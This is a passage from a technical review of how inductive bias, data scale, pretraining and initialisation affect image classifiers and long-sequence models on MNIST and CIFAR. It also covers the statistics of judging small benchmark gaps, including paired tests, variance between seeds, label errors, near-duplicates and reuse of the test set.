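Kernels also help explain the roles of locality and weight sharing. Novak, Xiao and colleagues proved in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* (2019) that without pooling, weight sharing has no effect on the predictions of an infinitely wide Bayesian network. This fits Neyshabur's finding that sharing adds little to a shallow network without global pooling. According to Mori and Weber's review of earlier work, Favero and colleagues (2021) found that locality, rather than translation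 invariance, determines the exponent β of a kernel's learning curve. Bietti and colleagues (2021) found that invariance reduces the number of examples needed by a factor close to the number of symmetries.

These two results are compatible. If invariance makes each example worth g examples, an error of C·n^(−β) becomes C·(gn)^(−β), which is lower by a factor of g^β but has the same exponent. A 32 × 32 image has 1,024 cyclic shifts. With β = 0.1, the value for simple kernels on CIFAR-10, making each example worth 1,024 would only halve the error. With β = 0.4, as on MNIST, it would divide the error by 16. Changing β has a larger effect as the training set grows, which may be why locality tends to matter more than invariance.

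The score gap between a network and its kernel reflects more than feature learning, because a finite network's limited width, finite learning rate and noise from training on small batches can each raise or lower its score. Karp and colleagues (2021) did prove that feature learning can matter on image-like data, by establishing a gap between trained convolutional networks and their tangent kernels. In Lahoti and colleagues' adaptation of their task, the first training step aligns the filter with the hidden pattern, which a fixed feature cannot do, and the threshold then screens out patches of noise.

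## Do the gaps survive more data, augmentation and pretraining?

A ranking of models on CIFAR-10 applies to training on 50,000 images, and the order can change with more data because the models' learning curves may have different slopes. Suppose a network with a strong bias towards image structure has an error of 10% at 50,000 images and an exponent β of 0.2, while a less specialised network has an error of 20% and an exponent of 0.3. When the training set grows m times, the ratio between their errors shrinks by a factor of m^0.1. The curves therefore cross at m = 2¹⁰, or about 51 million images, where both errors are 2.5%.

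If both exponents were 0.2, the curves would never cross. The less specialised network would always make twice as many errors, and would need 2⁵ = 32 times as many images to match the other. Built-in structure could therefore give either a temporary or a lasting advantage, and experiments at a single training set size cannot distinguish these cases.

### From ten images to 50,000

Zhouluo (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, trained an MLP, AlexNet (an early deep convolutional network) and five ResNets on subsets of CIFAR, without augmentation, weight decay or dropout. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for some of them.

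| Dataset and model | 5,000 images | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MLP | 43.3 | 47.5 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 54.7 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 55.7 | 62.3 | 68.1 | 72.1 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 64.0 | 73.8 | 79.5 | 82.4 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 59.1 | 71.1 | 79.1 | 83.5 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-100, MLP | 16.1 | 19.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 26.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 28.1 | 34.5 | 46.0 | 54.4 | 60.0 |

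In this range, more data widens the gap between the MLP and ResNet-18, from 21 to 31 points on CIFAR-10 and from 12 to 34 on CIFAR-100. From the smallest to the largest CIFAR-10 training set, ResNet-18's error falls with an exponent of about 0.4 and the MLP's with one of about 0.1. On both datasets, the MLP scores lower with 50,000 images than ResNet-18 does with 5,000. The MLP reaches over 97.5% accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 training set, so an inability to fit the data does not explain its low test score.

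On CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 does seem to overtake ResNet-18 as the training set grows. It trails by 4.9 points at 5,000 images and leads by 0.8 at 50,000. But Zhouluo used a single random seed and reports the best test accuracy reached during each run. In a separate experiment in the same paper, ResNet-18 reached 86.8% with the full training set, 1.2 points above the figure in the table, so the 0.8-point lead could be noise.

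Zhouluo also added input channels from a wavelet transform, which separates the coarse and fine detail in each part of an image. The extra channels raised the MLP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.2% to 61.2%, but lowered ResNet-18's from 86.8% to 85.0%. This fits the idea that convolution already extracts such information, while the MLP has to learn it.

On MNIST, the accuracy gap between a convolutional network and a simple neural network shrinks in percentage points as data are added. In exploratory notes, Michael Nielsen trained classifiers on one, five or ten images per digit. With one image per digit, a small convolutional network scored 56.9% and a simple neural network 42.0%. With 50,000 images in total, they scored 99.1% and 97.0%. The gap fell from 14.9 points to 2.1, but the simple network's error rate went from 1.3 to 3.4 times the convolutional network's.

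With ten images per digit, the convolutional network scored 86.5%, and adding copies of the images shifted by one pixel raised this to 92.1%. A classifier that used features from a ResNet-18 trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs reached only 83.0%. A suitable architecture and simple augmentation therefore helped more here than a large amount of loosely related data, at least when the pretrained network was used only to supply features. Nielsen put little effort into tuning the simple baselines and warns against treating them as a serious comparison.

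Tuning strongly affects accuracy on small datasets. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2022) compared ten specialised methods with an ordinary classifier on five small datasets. Tuning the ordinary classifier raised its accuracy by about 13 points and put it ahead of all but one of the specialised methods. The best settings combined small batches, low learning rates and strong weight decay. Zhouluo used the same learning rate for every network and no weight decay, so unsuitable settings may explain part of the gaps at 5,000 images.

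### Fully connected networks pretrained on 12 million images

Bachmann and colleagues tested whether far more data would let MLPs catch up. They pretrained MLPs for 800 epochs on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 12 million labelled photographs in 11,000 classes, which they reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They then fine-tuned the networks on each smaller dataset for 50 epochs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for comparison.

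| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 6 blocks, pretrained without augmentation | 69.9 | 43.0 | 15.2 |
| MLP, 6 blocks, pretrained with augmentation | 91.5 | 76.4 | 38.7 |
| MLP, 12 blocks, pretrained with augmentation | 94.2 | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| The same, averaged over 100 crops of each test image | 95.5 | 82.6 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-18 from scratch, with augmentation | 93.2 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

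The best pretrained MLP beats this ResNet-18 on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, the best pretrained MLP scores 25.6 points more than the weakest one. Augmentation accounts for 21.6 of those points, the extra depth for 2.7, and averaging over crops for 1.3.

Pretraining on 12 million photographs without augmentation left the six-block MLP at 69.9%, below the 75.4% it reaches when trained on CIFAR-10 alone with augmentation. Augmentation therefore does more than enlarge the training set. From shifted and mirrored copies, the MLP can learn which changes leave a label the same, and some of this information is built into a convolutional network's design. The first-layer weights support this explanation, since they came to focus on small regions of the image with augmentation but remained largely unstructured without it, even after 12 million photographs. The MLP made up for its lack of built-in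 bias partly through more data and partly through the bias that researchers introduced with augmentation.

On ImageNet itself, the MLP remains 18 points behind ResNet-18 even with 100 crops per image, although the comparison is uneven because ResNet-18 received the photographs at their original resolution. Bachmann and colleagues suspect that the MLP struggles with fine distinctions between classes and with off-centre objects. The effect of cropping supports the second explanation, because crops add 8.2 points on ImageNet but only 1.3 on CIFAR-10, where objects are usually centred.

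The researchers also measured how error falls with the amount of computation, C, used for pretraining. The best results followed

E(C) = a(b + C)^(−α) + E∞,

where a, b and α are fitted constants and E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited computation. For a given budget, the best number of training images grew as C^0.65 and the best number of parameters as C^0.35. Ten times the computation is therefore best spent on about 4.5 times as many images and 2.2 times as many parameters. For transformers, earlier work found that both should grow at about the same rate, or 3.2 times each. Bachmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the MLP's weak inductive bias, which more examples have to offset.

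### Large batches and the theory of training

Bachmann and colleagues varied the batch size in pretraining and then tested the learned features with a linear classifier on CIFAR-100. Larger batches gave clearly better results for every length of training, even though a network updates its weights after each batch, so larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch. Convolutional networks usually lose accuracy as batches grow, and researchers have put much work into preventing this.

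Stochastic gradient descent has its own inductive bias, called implicit bias, which depends on the batch size. Theorists mostly study this bias in MLPs, because MLPs are mathematically simple, and use the results as a guide to other networks. If batch size has opposite effects in MLPs and convolutional networks, those results need to be checked on each architecture. Bachmann and colleagues still consider MLPs a good stand-in for studying transfer between datasets and the effects of scale.

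Large batches may not help all MLPs. On MNIST, Yadav and Bottou could match a published MLP score only with batches of five images or fewer. Perhaps large batches help mainly in long, heavily augmented pretraining, where overfitting is less likely.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has more image structure than an MLP, because it works on patches and treats each with the same weights, but less than a convolutional network. Three recent papers report what it achieves on CIFAR without pretraining on photographs, and how much better starting weights help:

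- *Towards Autoregressive Neural Network Parameter Generation* (2026) uses one network to generate starting weights for others, after training it on 160 small vision transformers.
- *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2025) first trains the transformer on data that a simple procedure generates and that contain no images.
- Saratchandran and Lucey (2026), in *Conditioned Initialization for Attention*, compare random starting weights with two designed schemes. Mimetic initialisation imitates patterns found in the attention weights of trained transformers. Their own scheme, conditioned initialisation, makes the attention layers easier to train.

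| Model and starting weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, random | 67.6 | | *Towards Autoregressive Neural Network Parameter Generation* |
| ViT-S/16, generated | 71.5 | | *Towards Autoregressive Neural Network Parameter Generation* |
| ViT, random | 91.3 | 68.5 | *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* |
| ViT, after non-image training | 92.8 | 72.0 | *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* |
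| ViT-Tiny, random | 92.4 | 71.7 | Saratchandran and Lucey |
| ViT-Tiny, mimetic | 93.6 | 75.0 | Saratchandran and Lucey |
| ViT-Tiny, conditioned | 94.1 | 75.3 | Saratchandran and Lucey |

The scores from random weights differ by 25 points on CIFAR-10, far more than any starting scheme adds. The lowest score comes from training for 100 epochs with 16-pixel patches. In Hassani and colleagues' experiments, ViT-Lite scored 15 points lower with patches of that size than with 4-pixel patches. The 91.3% score comes from 300 epochs with strong augmentation. *Powerful Design of Small Vision Transformer on CIFAR10* (2025) cites a small vision transformer's score of 80% as evidence that such models do badly on small datasets, but an ordinary one can evidently do much better. The best scores in the table are about the same as that of Bachmann and colleagues' ResNet-18.

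In conditioned initialisation, Saratchandran and Lucey start an attention layer's three weight matrices (query, key and value) with a condition number of 1, the lowest possible. The condition number is the ratio of a matrix's largest to its smallest singular value, and it measures how unevenly the matrix stretches different directions. The query and key matrices determine how much each patch contributes to the others, and the value matrix determines what it contributes. Saratchandran and Lucey prove that this initialisation tightens an upper bound on the condition number of the layer's derivatives with respect to its weights. In their ImageNet experiments the condition number itself also fell, which a tighter bound doesn't guarantee.

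The benefit of mimetic initialisation depends strongly on the dataset. It adds 21 points on Pets, a small collection of cat and dog photographs, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it adds only 0.2 points to a larger transformer, which we would expect if good starting weights supply information that a large training set also provides. Conditioned initialisation still adds 1.2 points to the same model on ImageNet, so easier training probably explains some of its benefit.

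The result with non-image data suggests that a good starting point doesn't need to contain information about what things look like. Pretraining on computer-generated pictures of fractals even lowered the later scores, to 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and 64.6% on CIFAR-100.

Pretraining on photographs helps far more. A vision transformer pretrained on about 300 million images reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.5% for the best pretrained MLP. The transformer was pretrained on about 25 times as many images as the MLP, so the remaining gap is not due to architecture alone.

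### Reading images one pixel at a time

Researchers also use MNIST and CIFAR to compare models designed for long sequences. They turn each image into a list of pixels, row by row, with 784 entries for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR. Vertical neighbours are then 28 or 32 steps apart, and the model has to learn that they are adjacent in the image. Permuted sequential MNIST also applies the same random shuffle to the pixels of every image, as in the permutation control.

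A recurrent network updates a hidden state after each pixel, while a transformer relates all the pixels through attention. A state-space model is a recurrent network with a linear update,

xₙ = A xₙ₋₁ + B uₙ,  yₙ = C xₙ,

where uₙ is the current pixel, xₙ the hidden state and yₙ the output. Substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives yₙ = Σₖ C Aᵏ B uₙ₋ₖ. The model therefore applies a convolution along the sequence, with a filter whose entries are C Aᵏ B. The designers of S4, an influential state-space model, chose starting weights that make this filter decay slowly, so that distant pixels can affect the output.

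Sequential MNIST now separates the best models poorly. *LongSpike* (2026) reports 99.62% accuracy for its state-space model and 99.63% for S4, a difference of one test image. On the permuted version, the two models score 98.51% and 98.70%. Several recurrent networks built for long sequences reach 96% to 97% on this version, according to *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation* (2026). Shuffling the pixels multiplies S4's error by 3.5, about as much as it did for Ivan's convolutional network.

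Accuracy gaps between architectures can be larger on sequential CIFAR-10. *Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling* (2026) reports a recurrent network that clearly beats a transformer on this task. The Long Range Arena, a set of six long-sequence tasks, includes a greyscale version, on which the benchmark's original transformer scored 42.4% and S4 later scored 88.7%. Results like these encouraged researchers to look for alternatives to transformers.

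Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, argued that such comparisons greatly exaggerate the differences between architectures. They added a self-pretraining stage that uses only the task's own training images. Half the pixels in each image are hidden, and the model learns to fill them in before it trains on the labels as usual. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| CIFAR-10 version and model | From scratch | With self-pretraining |
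|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, original transformer | 42.4 | 74.2 |
| Greyscale, larger transformer | 75.0 | 86.0 |
| Greyscale, S4 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Greyscale, S4 with random starting weights | 75.6 | 87.3 |
| Colour, transformer | 79.4 | 90.3 |
| Colour, S4 | 91.1 | 91.7 |

Self-pretraining reduces S4's lead over the transformer from 11.7 points to 1.4 on colour images. On greyscale images, a larger transformer with a better encoding of pixel positions closed 32.6 points of the original 46-point gap without any pretraining. Self-pretraining then reduced the remaining gap from 13.6 points to 3.3.

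S4's designed starting weights gave it a 13.1-point advantage when it was trained from scratch, but only a 2.1-point advantage after self-pretraining. The model could therefore learn most of what those weights provide from the training images.

The gain does not come from extra computation. When Amos and colleagues fixed the total at 150 epochs and spent a fifth of them on self-pretraining, the transformer still improved from 75.0% to 84.5%. The benefit also held for transformers with 100,000 to 10 million parameters. Even pretraining on text helped. A small language model fine-tuned on the pixel sequences scored 67.4%, against 52.6% for the same network started from random weights.

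Researchers still rank sequence models by training them from scratch. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) lists 88.6% accuracy on greyscale CIFAR for S4 but 69.8% for Mamba, a newer state-space model whose update rule changes with the input. That gap may be a poor guide to Mamba's general abilities. *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025) describes a version with an added bias term and a few other changes that does well on the Long Range Arena and no worse than the original on language tasks. Rankings also depend on the task. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) compared eleven efficient transformers and found that the top three on the image task differed from the top three on the whole benchmark.

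### Why self-pretraining helps

Amos and colleagues attribute the gain from self-pretraining to better generalisation, because their models usually fitted the training data almost perfectly even when trained from scratch. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces most of the gain with a small transformer, whose accuracy on greyscale CIFAR rose from 50% to 72%, but explains it differently. Self-pretraining also raised the transformer's accuracy on the training data, which suggests that training on labels alone had failed to find good weights. Both explanations could be right, because a small transformer may underfit data that a larger one overfits.

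Coser and colleagues traced the problem to attention. Freezing the attention weights at their random starting values raised the accuracy of a model trained from scratch from 50.3% to 53.5%, so training those weights on labels had not helped. A one-layer transformer trained from scratch scored 48.6%. Copying only the query and key weights from a self-pretrained model raised this to 60.7%, while copying all the other weights instead gave 50.2%.

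After self-pretraining, each pixel attended mainly to nearby positions in the sequence, so the transformer had learned a form of locality. Building a preference based on distance into the attention layers helped models trained from scratch, but they reached only 59.6%.

A simplified calculation suggests why labels alone don't teach this pattern. At the start of training, every pixel attends about equally to all the others. The classifier averages the outputs at all positions, so its prediction depends only on the total attention each pixel receives. Attention can shift towards neighbours without changing these totals. The gradient of the label error is then zero in that direction, so gradient descent doesn't make the shift. Filling in hidden pixels, by contrast, requires a correct output at each position. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, so attending to them immediately reduces the error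 on this task.

### Does inductive bias matter only when data are scarce?

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that inductive bias is not crucial at large scale. The pretrained MLP's CIFAR scores and the small effect of mimetic initialisation on ImageNet support this conclusion. If they are right, the gaps on CIFAR are mainly due to its small training set.

Another interpretation is that inductive bias still determines how much data and computation a network needs to reach a given score. The MLP needed 240 times as many labelled images as CIFAR-10 contains to overtake a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 alone. It also needed more computation in total, although an MLP uses very little per image. Bachmann and colleagues estimate training computation as three times the operations per image, multiplied by the number of images and epochs. For the 12-block MLP, that comes to about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.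 Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for as long as 1,000 epochs would take about 8 × 10¹⁶, roughly a fortieth as many. However, one pretraining run can serve many tasks, and the extra data and computation may not matter where photographs are plentiful.

These two views are partly compatible, because whether data is scarce depends on the model. Without augmentation, ResNet-18 reaches 85.6% on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 images, while an MLP fell short of that level even with 12 million more. The stronger claim, that an MLP would eventually overtake convolutional networks given the same data, remains untested. Bachmann and colleagues expected this to require a larger scale than they could manage, since by their account even transformers need billions of labelled images to do it.

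Self-pretraining closed most of the gap between transformers and S4 without adding any images, so the gap was partly due to the training signal rather than the amount of data.

The most direct measurement of how much extra data a poorly matched bias requires comes from tasks without images. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained transformers and recurrent networks to track a state that changes step by step. As the sequences grew longer and the number of possible states increased, the amount of data needed rose much faster for transformers than for recurrent networks. On such tasks, a training set large enough to make up for a poorly matched bias at one level of difficulty will be too small at the next level.

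## How small a difference between models can the test sets establish?

Researchers now often compare models whose scores differ by a few tenths of a percentage point or less. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) reports MNIST accuracies of 99.34% for a small network modelled on the fruit fly's visual system, 99.22% for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and 99.38% for one pretrained on ImageNet. The models made 66, 78 and 62 errors on the 10,000 test images, and a different 10,000 digits could easily have ranked them differently.

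### Sampling error

Suppose a model misclassifies a fraction p of all images of the relevant kind. Each randomly drawn test image then adds one error with probability p, and this contribution has variance p(1 − p). Over n independent images the variances add up, so the number of errors has variance np(1 − p), and the error rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true value, which gives the interval

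error rate ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n),

with the measured error rate standing in for the unknown p. For 10,000 images, the interval is about 0.2 points either way at an error of 1%, and about 0.4 points at 5%. (The formula assumes a bell curve, so it becomes unreliable when a model makes only a handful of errors.)

The intervals for the three MNIST scores, 66 ± 16, 78 ± 17 and 62 ± 15 errors, all overlap. This does not mean that the models are equally good, because each interval allows for a test set with unusually many hard images, which would raise the error of every model at once.

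### Comparing two models on the same images

Yadav and Bottou avoid this problem with a paired comparison, which uses only the test images on which exactly one of two models is wrong. Let n₁₂ be the number of images that only model 1 gets wrong, and n₂₁ the number that only model 2 gets wrong. Images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so the difference between the error rates is (n₁₂ − n₂₁)/n. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The difference n₁₂ − n₂₁ would then have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(n₁₂ + n₂₁). Model 1 is worse with 95% confidence if

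n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.645 · √(n₁₂ + n₂₁).

The factor is 1.645 when the researcher tests whether one particular model is worse, and 1.96 when testing whether either model is worse than the other.

In Yadav and Bottou's worked example, one model makes 200 errors and the other makes 170. Their separate intervals, 2.0% ± 0.27 and 1.7% ± 0.25, overlap. But the models share 160 errors, so 40 belong only to the first and 10 only to the second. The difference of 30 is far above the threshold of 1.645 × √50 = 11.6, so the first model is clearly worse. If the models shared no errors, the threshold would be 1.645 × √370 = 31.6, and a difference of 30 would not be enough.

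Two models' published scores do not show how many errors the models share, but the number of images on which they disagree cannot exceed their combined number of errors. The table shows roughly how large a gap, in percentage points, is needed to establish a difference on 10,000 images when both models have about the error rate in the first column.

| Error rate | 95% interval for one model | Gap needed if no errors are shared | Gap needed if half are shared |
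|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | ± 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 1% | ± 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 5% | ± 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 20% | ± 0.78 | 1.04 | 0.74 |

VGG-11 made 37 errors on MNIST and ResNet-18 made 41. If these are single training runs, the difference of four passes the test only if the two networks disagree on just four images and ResNet-18 is wrong on all of them. With a five-to-one split, the threshold is 4.03, just above the difference. Even a four-to-nothing split fails an exact calculation, because a fair coin lands heads four times in a row one time in 16, or 6% of the time. On the 50,000 recovered test digits the order reverses, with error rates of 0.53% for VGG-11 and 0.51% for ResNet-18. That difference of about ten images passes the test only if the networks disagree on at most 36 digits.

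VGG-11's lead over LeNet-5, by contrast, is statistically significant. The two differ by 45 errors on the standard test set, and the threshold for significance is at most 17.9, however their errors overlap. On Fashion-MNIST, the CCT and ResNet-110 differ by 24 errors, which would be significant only if the two models shared at least 350 of their roughly 450 errors each.

Li, Yamauchi and colleagues ran exact paired tests on CIFAR-10, where their models make many more errors. Pretraining on MNIST lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.97 points and raised an MLP's by 1.10. After a correction for testing several models, the probability that a change at least this large would arise by chance was 3.4% for ResNet-18 and 8.5% for the MLP. The MLP's change is larger but less certain because its two versions classify more images differently.

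### Variation between training runs

A paired test compares two trained networks, but researchers usually want to compare two methods. Training twice with the same method gives two different networks, because the starting weights, the order of the images and the augmentation are random. A number called the seed determines these random choices. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 500 different seeds. The spread of accuracies stopped shrinking once training had converged, so training for longer does not eliminate the variation between seeds.

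Using the same seed for both methods probably doesn't make a small difference easier to establish. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing a single bit of the starting weights produces about as much variation as changing all the random choices, and almost any change of method disturbs training more than a one-bit change does.

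Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured this variation with 60,000 runs for each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage was almost entirely specific to the images in the first half.

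This happens because the networks' errors on different images are almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. If εᵢ is the fraction of runs that misclassify image i, independent errors give the test error a variance between runs of

(1/n²) · Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

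The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value is 0.149. Only the excess can come from real differences in quality. Jordan estimates that accuracies would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points if the networks were tested on an unlimited supply of similar images.

For tasks with two classes, the spread in test error between runs can be predicted from the error rate. Suppose that when a fraction q of the networks assign an image to class A, the image has a probability q of belonging to A, as is roughly true of trained networks. Whichever class the image belongs to, its error has a variance of q(1 − q) between runs. The average error on such images is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, twice the variance. The variance of the test error is therefore about half the error rate divided by n, the number of test images. Jordan checked this on all 511 ways of dividing CIFAR-10's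 classes into two groups, and the predictions fitted almost perfectly.

Jordan's figures imply that a paired test on two fully trained networks already allows for nearly all the variation between runs. When two runs of the same method are compared, exactly one of them is wrong on about 420 test images. The paired test therefore gives their difference a standard deviation of √420, or 20.5 images, and the measured spread implies 21. At this level of accuracy, a comparison of single runs can establish which of two methods is better only if they differ by at least 0.34 percentage points. Averaging ten runs of each method reduces the uncertainty from seeds to about a third, but it does not remove the sampling error, because every run uses the same test images.

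The paired test is not enough when training is short or unstable. After four epochs, the accuracy of Jordan's networks had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, while independent errors would produce only 0.22, so some networks really were better than others. Augmentation also affects how much networks vary. Those trained without it had 3.5 times the variance of those trained with it on a fifth of the data, although both groups averaged about 87.5%.

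### Wrong labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) searched ten test sets, including three of the four discussed here, for wrong labels. Trained models flagged the images with the most doubtful labels, and five paid workers reviewed each one. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

| Test set | Images flagged | Labels judged wrong | Majority for the model's suggested label |
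|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 318 |

The true numbers are probably higher, since the workers saw only flagged images. On ImageNet, experts also checked a sample of unflagged images, which raised the estimate from 6% to about 20%.

On MNIST and CIFAR-100, the leading models now make fewer errors than there are wrong labels. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts the best MNIST accuracy at about 99.87%, or 13 errors, against 15 wrong labels. Such a model must have matched at least two labels that the workers rejected. The best CIFAR-100 score, 97.15%, means 285 errors against 585 wrong labels, so that model matched at least 300 rejected labels. The workers may often have been mistaken, which is plausible for tiny pictures of similar classes, or the model may have learned the original labellers' habits from the training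 set, where the same mistakes occur.

Northcutt and colleagues found some evidence of such learning. Correcting the labels left the ranking of models essentially unchanged, but the order reversed on the corrected images alone, where smaller models did better than larger ones. For CIFAR-10 this result rests on 18 images, far too few to rank the 13 models they tested. ImageNet has 1,428 such images and shows the same pattern.

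A wrong label does not affect a paired comparison if both models give the same answer, but it does harm when one model classifies the image correctly and loses a point for it. Among the best models, such cases may make up much of the remaining disagreement. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a single label per image is optimal for ranking models when annotators are unreliable, so collecting more labels for each image is not necessarily the best remedy.

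### Near-duplicates

Some CIFAR test images have a near copy in the training set, so a network can classify them from memory. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, used the internal features of a small convolutional network to find the most similar training image for each test image. They inspected the pairs in order of similarity until 20 in a row were clearly different. They counted two images as duplicates if they were edited versions of one photograph, or separate photographs whose differences were noticeable only on a second look. Including matches within the test set, 3.25% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's have duplicates.

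Some CIFAR-10 test images have duplicates in the training set. ResNet-110 misclassified none of these images, compared with 5.3% of the whole test set. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicated test images with new pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images and retested six convolutional networks. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. Only two networks swapped places in the ranking, and their original results had differed by a single image.

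Memorisation explains only part of this rise. ResNet-110 made 51 more errors on the new version of CIFAR-10, although at most 325 images had been replaced. It must therefore have misclassified at least 15% of the replacements, about three times its error rate on the rest of the test set. The replacements seem to be harder to classify than the other test images.

The number of duplicates also depends on the definition. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) included any pair that shows the same object in the same pose, and counted about 800 duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set, more than twice as many as Barz and Denzler. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) used another definition and had crowd workers judge the candidate pairs.

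In *Training on test data*, Geier (2019) removed 5.98% of the Fashion-MNIST test images as near-duplicates, and the accuracy of four simple classifiers fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. It fell most for a linear model, which has far too few parameters to memorise individual images, so the removed images were probably easy because they look typical of their class. Duplicates are hardly a problem in MNIST. Yadav and Bottou found only three duplicated digits in the whole NIST collection, and MNIST's creators had already removed the one that fell within their selection.

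### Easy images and unequal tuning

MNIST's test set is less informative than its size suggests, because about half of its images, those written by Census Bureau employees, are so clean that models misclassify few of them. If all 37 of VGG-11's errors are on the other half, written by students, then the model would make about 74 errors on a test set of 10,000 student digits. The random spread of a count grows only with its square root, so the uncertainty would shrink from 32% of the error rate to 23%.

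The interval formula also treats every digit as an independent draw, but only 48 employees wrote the clean half and at most 250 students wrote the rest. A network that misreads one of a student's 4s will probably misread others by the same student, so the uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives.

The next table compares these limits with recently reported gaps between strong models, in percentage points. The MNIST gap is between the fruit-fly network and the pretrained ResNet-18, and the Fashion-MNIST gap is between the CCT and ResNet-110. Each CIFAR gap is between the best scores on two websites that track records.

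| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between strong models | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.19 |
| 95% interval for one of these scores | ± 0.16 | ± 0.40 | ± 0.14 | ± 0.33 |
| Standard deviation between runs | | | 0.15 | |
| Labels judged wrong | 0.15 | | 0.54 | 5.85 |
| Change in accuracy without duplicates | | −0.4 to −0.9 | −0.41 | −2.73 |

Only the CIFAR-100 gap is larger than its sampling error, and CIFAR-100 is also the dataset with the most wrong labels and duplicates.

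Unequal tuning can outweigh all of these. For ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, Li, Yamauchi and colleagues report 83.4% accuracy and Bachmann and colleagues 93.2%. That difference is almost 90 times the gap between the record scores. The two networks may also differ in design, but in the experiments of Brigato and colleagues, which used few images per class, tuning alone made a difference of about 13 points. No statistical test on the final predictions can detect unequal tuning, because the weaker model really does make more errors.

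### Repeated use of the same test images

The formulas so far assume that nobody used the test images to choose the model. In practice, researchers look at their test scores, keep the changes that helped, and build on other people's published improvements. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, each of which may rest on many unpublished runs.

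Picking the best of several random seeds can raise a model's test score. The best of Jordan's networks exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with an average of 94.42%. Choosing that seed would remove a tenth of the errors on the test set but almost none on new images. If years of reported progress came mainly from such luck, the newest models would do little or no better than older ones on new images.

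The Bonferroni correction, a simple safeguard, divides the permitted 5% risk of a false conclusion by the number of comparisons. Yadav and Bottou applied it to a case where one model made 200 errors and another made 170. After 50 experiments, the interval for the first model's error rate widens to 2% ± 0.5, which no longer excludes the second model's rate. The paired comparison, however, remains valid even when it is one of 4,545 comparisons. Repeated use should therefore make a test set's absolute error rates unreliable much sooner than its rankings. The correction is only a rough guide, because it assumes that researchers fixed all the comparisons in advance, which they rarely do.

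### The recovered MNIST digits

The 50,000 recovered digits offer the cleanest check on the effects of reusing the test set, because MNIST's creators left them out when they cut the original test set to 10,000 images, and nobody had used them to select a model. Yadav and Bottou tested ten models on them, including four from a public MNIST challenge, labelled A to D here. The table gives error rates in per cent.

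| Model | Standard test set | 50,000 recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge model A | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Challenge model C | 0.46 | 0.56 |
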